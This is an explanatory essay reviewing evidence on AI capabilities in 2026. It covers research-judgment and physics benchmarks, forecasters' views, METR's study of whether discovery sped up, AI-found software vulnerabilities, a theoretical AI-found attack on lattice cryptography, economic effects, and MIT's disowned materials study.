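Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They used shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The agents did all the engineering for two such questions, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about these evaluations, identifies creativity and judgment as the main weaknesses. Two questions are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer their own approach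 to a rival one, though they also know best what a good answer would need.

The TASTE test measures judgment alone. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two of three newer models scored close to chance and the third scored below it.

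With only 92 pairs, random guessing would produce a score between about 40 and 60 per cent 19 times out of 20. The best score in August is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the lower scores in November don't necessarily mean that models have become worse. But the scores do suggest that models improved little or not at all at this kind of judgment during a year of major progress in mathematics.

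METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ordinary office work can be difficult too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

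### Do models succeed only where answers are cheap to check?

The usual explanation is that models do best where a computer can check answers quickly, because they have had the most training there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

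The way people test models could explain part of the pattern. It is easier to notice that a model has proved a theorem than that it has become better at choosing a research topic. If human experts agree on the better proposal only about three times in four, even a model with perfect judgment could not score close to 100 per cent on a test based on their choices.

Physics allows a more direct comparison because two groups of physicists tested the same models on different kinds of work. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) collected 56 tasks from 42 physicists, based on research projects that had each taken at least two weeks. The agent received only general instructions, like those a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. It had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. A program checked the numerical results, and another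 AI agent assessed the paper against criteria written by the physicists.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved a well-defined physics calculation | 92% | 98% |
| Got the right numbers in a research project | 46% | 39% |
| Also met all the essential criteria for the research | 27% | 23% |

The success rates drop in two stages. The first drop is larger, and taste or writing quality can't explain it, because a program checked the numbers. Models can therefore fail even when the final answer is easy to check. The second drop, from 46 to 27 per cent for Opus 5.5, comes from criteria that only an expert or an AI judge could assess.

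One likely reason is that the agents couldn't use that check while they were working. An AI writing a proof in Lean gets immediate feedback on each mistake and can try again. An agent in a physics project has to devise its own checks. You et al. had experts review GPT-6 Astra's runs, and they blamed insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48 per cent of the failures. In a typical case, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. Poor physical intuition played a part in 34 per cent, such as when an agent kept adjusting the wrong part of a faulty calculation. Few failures came from not knowing enough physics.

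The experts also found that 9 of Astra's 168 runs had failed because of marking errors. Correcting these raised its pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 per cent, so the original marking had missed about a quarter of its real successes. You et al. then fixed the faulty tasks and reran or regraded the affected results, so the table reflects these corrections. The projects were also much longer than the calculations, which probably explains some of the gap.

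Epoch AI's training test fits the same explanation. A computer could score each new method, but only after an expensive training run, so the models could try far fewer ideas than in mathematics. Success seems to depend on whether a model can check its own attempts cheaply and often.

When answers are easy to check, a model can discard bad ideas, but it still has to come up with a good one. Wang and colleagues collected 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, for which a short program can check any proposed answer. Most leading models solved fewer than 10 per cent, although GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results.

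The weaknesses may not be permanent. METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, and developers may find better ways to train models for those tasks.

### Do the standards keep shifting?

People who are impressed by AI often complain that whatever it achieves stops counting as intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made this point around 1970, when he defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

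In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

But he had a good reason to change his mind. He had valued chess as a sign of other abilities, and a book published in 1979 implied that a machine like Deep Blue would have general intelligence. Deep Blue then showed that a machine could play chess without those other abilities.

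Physicists may now be going through something similar. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their field has traditionally prized the ability to solve concrete problems, which students have to show in competitions and exams. Now that AI can solve such problems, they stress that a physicist must also construct theories, ask the right questions and turn them into calculations. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is still interesting.

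Physicists needed those skills before AI existed, so expecting them of AI is not a new standard. An exam could leave them out because students who did well on it often developed them later. Nobody had a reason to test them separately until a machine passed the exam without them. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify these weaknesses, so their impressions deserve less weight than the 49 correct answers.

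A critic who changes standards should be able to explain what the old test failed to measure and name a result that would pass the new one. Cole Wyeth met the second condition in 2025 by agreeing that a proof of any genuine open conjecture would count. A critic who only says that the latest result isn't real intelligence has made a claim that no evidence could refute. Enthusiasts can change standards too, by quoting whichever test a model has just passed and ignoring the ones it failed.

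### Tests fixed in advance

The best remedy is to write down the test before anyone knows the result. Forecasting sites do this with resolution rules, which specify what evidence will settle a question. These rules can matter more than the question. As an invented example, suppose that a site had asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026:

| Rule for answering "yes" | Answer as of early December 2026 |
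|---|---|
| The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize | No, because of the two-year wait |
| The institute states that the problem is settled | Unclear: it wrote that Navier–Stokes had "apparently been settled" |
| Lean accepts a proof of Mathlib's own statement of the problem | Yes, for the Riemann hypothesis |
| AI finds the proof without help from experts | Disputed |

Two forecasters could therefore have made the same prediction about mathematics and received opposite scores.

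Rules can also fail because the test changes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR then introduced harder tasks, so although the November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January forecast, it doesn't show whether she was right in January or in March.

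METR had good reason to add harder tasks, because models could already solve nearly all the old ones. Replacing the old tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The Nobel Turing Challenge aims for AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. The challenge is a better test of general ability than any single theorem because a system must succeed on more than one problem. But judges have wide discretion over what counts as "Nobel-quality", and human scientists often wait decades for a Nobel Prize.

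DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a more specific test. According to The Free Press Journal's *‘It’s Soon’* (October 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

The test's main strengths are that the system couldn't have read the answer and that physicists could easily recognize it. For example, the theory should account for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. The test would also show whether the system can invent a new theory, which physics calculations do not.

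This test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail because it had learned too little to reason well. The testers would also know the answer, and could give it away by asking about gravity and geometry in the same question. As with Sarnak's proposed test in mathematics, success would be much more informative than failure, since hardly any human physicist could have passed.

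### What forecasters concluded

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and in 2025 he had asked why language models had made no discoveries. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

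This argument depends only on AI progressing in AI research as it has in mathematics, after which it could help to overcome its own remaining weaknesses. It can hold even if proving theorems doesn't show that a model can do everything else. Such progress in AI research is plausible, because much of the work consists of writing code and improving measurable scores. But models have done badly on the tests of training methods and research judgment, which cover other parts of the job.

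Forecasters who extend METR's trend may also be too optimistic about ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such projections with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. That gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from Naam's use of estimates converted from another index of AI ability into METR's units. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks.

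Others expect a longer wait than Patel. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil and Patel had seen the same proofs, so most of their disagreement must be about how far success in mathematics carries over to other work.

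Past forecasts give some reason to lean towards Patel. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

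Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. One would expect the biggest surprises on a test like this, because its answers can be checked. But superforecasters also underestimated revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

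## Has discovery sped up, and have the results reached practice?

A long list of solved problems doesn't show that discovery has sped up, because people might have solved the same problems that year anyway, or given up other work to check what AI produced. One way to test for a speedup is to use records that people were already keeping for other reasons, such as the number of security flaws found in a program or the strength of a chess engine. If AI has sped up discovery, these numbers should rise faster than they did before.

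This test has advantages over judging announcements one by one. A company can't leave its failures out of a record that someone else keeps, and AI help affects the total even if nobody mentions it. But a faster rise in the total doesn't show what caused it, and a simple count gives a trivial discovery the same weight as a great one.

In August 2026, METR tested whether the pace of discovery had changed around January of that year. It found that the discovery of software flaws had sped up sharply and that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up, but it found no clear acceleration in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained.

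### Security flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. Developers publish the ones they confirm, so there are counts going back many years. The last column below converts METR's 2026 figures to a yearly rate:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Marked as involving AI | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | About 8 times |
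| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18, and perhaps 9 more | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | About 2.5 times |

AI clearly found many of the flaws in cURL, which transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL, which encrypts it. The cause of the rise at Microsoft is less clear. Only 1.3 per cent of the entries there mention AI, though some finders may have used it without saying so. METR also suggests that fear of AI may have led people to spend more on ordinary searches.

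In 2025, two of the nine new flaws in cURL were rated above the lowest severity, compared with 14 of the 36 in 2026. But only three of those 14 were marked as involving AI.

According to the security company VulnCheck, whose figures METR quotes, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used was only 10 per cent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45 per cent. Perhaps attackers have no use for most of the new flaws, or developers fix them in time. It may also be too early to tell, because attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

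Large numbers of reports kept arriving after METR's survey. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how these reports had changed. Early AI-generated reports were often nonsense, with invented functions and crashes, and in February cURL stopped paying for reports. Later reports were mostly accurate, although many described bugs that posed no security risk.

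By 9 October, cURL had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg's newsletter of that date. Engineers at the company Aisle had used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person ever had (Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026)). In November, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more in a single email. The service itself rated 44 of them low severity and one medium (Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026)).

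Finding flaws is now easier than assessing and fixing them. Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess and rarely includes a fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he announced that the project would handle all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. He described the main developers as "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink".

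### Lists of open problems

For mathematics, METR used lists that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could solve anything on them. By August, AI had helped to solve two of the listed problems and half of a third. The two were the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and Problem 44 from Ben Green's list. The half was the question about non-sofic groups in Green's Problem 100.

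METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, and a rough calculation supports that. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. That rate would give about 1.2 solutions between January and mid-August 2026. There were three, counting the half as a whole and including one that METR did not credit to AI. Chance alone would produce three or more about 11 per cent of the time. None of the 78 geometry problems on another list, the Open Problems Project, had a solution credited to AI.

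Other measures were harder to interpret. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but AI also makes it easier to write papers that contain little. The rate of solutions to Erdős problems seemed to rise in 2024, before AI was solving many of them, and METR couldn't explain why.

The autumn results greatly strengthen the case that discovery has sped up. METR had considered the seven Millennium Prize problems too few to reveal a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one between 2000 and August 2026. AI then produced solutions to two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, within eleven weeks. A list this short can't reveal a small change of pace, but it can reveal one this large. Both problems are also on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis was on David Hilbert's in 1900.

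However, OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Millennium problems. Once companies compete to solve a famous list of problems, progress on that list will probably overstate progress in the rest of mathematics.

### Algorithms

METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven records of algorithms. For example, the chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57 per cent against them. Stockfish's developers credited a language model in only one of its main updates, which made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

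Gurobi's software solves planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. Its yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 sped it up by 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent. METR had no 2026 release to examine, so these figures could not show any effect of AI models from that year.

AI set a record in a contest to train a small image-recognition model quickly, cutting the previous best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. But people had made improvements of that size before.

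Another of the seven records was the matrix multiplication exponent, and METR's conclusion about it held for less than two months. OpenAI has since proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, so that record can't be improved further. The other six records measure how well actual programs perform.

### Why some fields sped up more than others

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents did best where progress is easy to verify, such as in finding vulnerabilities and optimizing software. That fits the rise in vulnerabilities, but it makes the flat records for algorithms more puzzling, because those records also measure optimization.

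METR suggests several explanations. Companies may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities; Anthropic, for instance, pledged up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better suited to some fields than others, and some records may be too poor to show a change. Secrecy could also matter, because someone who finds a flaw usually has to tell the developers to get it fixed, whereas an AI company that finds a faster way to train models has good reason to keep it secret.

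Another possible explanation is that someone looking for a vulnerability needs to find only one mistake in a large program, while someone improving Stockfish has to beat the combined result of 13 years of tuning.

### The attack on lattice cryptography

A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, including the widely used RSA system. Nobody has built one yet, but spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once one exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published standards meant to resist quantum computers. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large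 internet company.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind these standards, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One paper describes a new quantum attack.

The standards rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. The equations 2a + b = 11 and a + 3b = 18 are easy to solve, giving a = 3 and b = 5. But no known method can find the unknowns in a practical amount of time when there are hundreds of them, each total is slightly wrong, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Mathematicians can restate this as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

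ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space by arranging the numbers in their equations in square blocks with 256 rows. Each row is a shifted copy of the one above, with some signs changed, so 256 numbers can describe a block of 65,536. Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns "structured", and the new attack exploits the pattern.

For a fixed number of blocks, the cost of the attack grows roughly like n^(log n), where n is the size of a block. That is much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. But an attack whose cost grows slowly can still be the more expensive one at every size people use. Here is an invented comparison:

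| Block size n | Old attack: 2^(n/2) steps | New attack: 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |

The new attack in this example wins easily at a block size of 8,192 but is hopeless at 256. The real standards increase security by adding more blocks of 256 rather than using larger ones, so they stay at the size where the new attack performs worst.

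The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment on the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the attack at far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards. 2^1000 has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. Three days later, NIST (2026) announced that it "remains confident" in its standards.

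The experts had more time than these dates suggest, because Anthropic had shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. In the meantime, false rumours spread that somebody had broken RSA.

This major theoretical result left the standards in place but affected the experts' advice. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and doesn't know whether that will ever make it practical. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining systems that rely on different mathematics, and standardizing more alternatives. Anthropic's other three papers strengthen the case for the less efficient lattices that lack the repeating pattern. Both CIRG and NIST want organizations to go ahead with moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break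 the old systems with far less effort.

CIRG also asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks and how much effort they put into each. Failed attacks are evidence that a cryptographic system is secure, though failed attempts don't weaken a mathematical proof. People trust a cryptographic system partly because capable attackers have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic reported finding no better attack for ordinary computers, but how reassuring that is depends on how much effort went into the search.

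An attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, was a less sweeping result but had a more direct effect. One researcher developed the attack with Claude over a week, and Anthropic published it in July. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. The security vendor Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the system 17 hours after the announcement, though they had known about the attack since June. The attack removed a flawed candidate before anyone was using it, so no software had to change.

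There may be more important results that outsiders can't judge. On 2 December, US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". These discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice results, and a record of public discoveries would not include them.

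### Effects on the economy

The clearest effect of AI on the US economy so far comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Furman estimates that this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, mainly because he assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which do not count towards GDP.

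The boom also came with a rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more. Including this effect brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. Furman stresses that this figure comes from just one model.

These estimates measure spending on AI, not its usefulness. Building a data centre would raise GDP for a while even if nobody used it. Productivity, or how much people produce per hour of work, is a better measure of usefulness. Furman sees some signs that AI has raised productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds only a small effect. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI could have caused it.

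Surveys of businesses give a similar picture. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI has made me more productive | 80% of those who use it in their work |
| AI has added something to my organization's profit | 37%, about the same as in 2025 |
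| AI accounts for at least 5 per cent of profit, and its effect is significant | About 6% |

The 37 per cent is a share of respondents, though it is often quoted as a share of companies. Many respondents may not know exactly what AI has done for profits, and they may also overestimate their own productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

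Company-wide gains are smaller than personal gains partly because speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. If writing takes a fifth of an employee's time and AI halves it, the employee saves only a tenth of the working day. The company gains nothing if the finished reports then wait for a manager's approval. cURL has the same problem, because AI finds flaws faster than its developers can assess them. Similarly, an AI-designed drug still has to go through years of trials.

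Companies may therefore have to reorganize before they benefit. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that much depends on the investments a company makes alongside AI. In McKinsey's survey, the companies with the largest gains had redesigned how they work instead of adding AI to existing routines. This doesn't prove that reorganizing caused the gains, because well-run companies may be more likely both to reorganize and to make money.

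Mathematical results are especially unlikely to show up in economic statistics, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave their proofs away. In one paper, Carollo and colleagues find little effect on productivity but cite the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is speeding up research.

The effects could also stay small. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the views of two economists. Daron Acemoglu of MIT argued in 2024 that very large gains were unlikely given the tasks AI was meant to do, while Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford sees the potential for massive gains. The figures so far fit either view, because a large but delayed effect looks the same at first as a small one. The figures also mostly describe the economy before the autumn of 2026.

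### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, there seemed to be much stronger evidence that AI speeds up research. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a study of 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US company. The company had supposedly given them an AI tool for designing materials, with randomly chosen groups getting it at different times. The study reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and that patent applications rose by 39 per cent. It also reported that the best scientists almost doubled their output, while the bottom third hardly benefited.

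People wanted this kind of evidence because random assignment would have separated the effect of AI from everything else. Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the paper and reported their concerns to the university. In May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the author had left the university. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing privacy laws.

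The study had already influenced discussions and forecasts of AI's effect on science, although no journal had published it. One blogger admitted in The BS Detector's *AI materials and fraud oh my* to reading only the press coverage, because the main result seemed "reasonable and expected". Surprising claims, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, attract people who look for mistakes, but few people check a plausible average. Readers couldn't have checked this one properly anyway, because they didn't know which company the data came from.

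MIT's statement leaves the question of whether AI helps materials scientists where it was before the study. A replacement study would need data that other researchers can inspect and an independent check of the materials the scientists made. Without that check, a count of new materials could be wrong in the same way as the A-Lab's, even if all the data were genuine.
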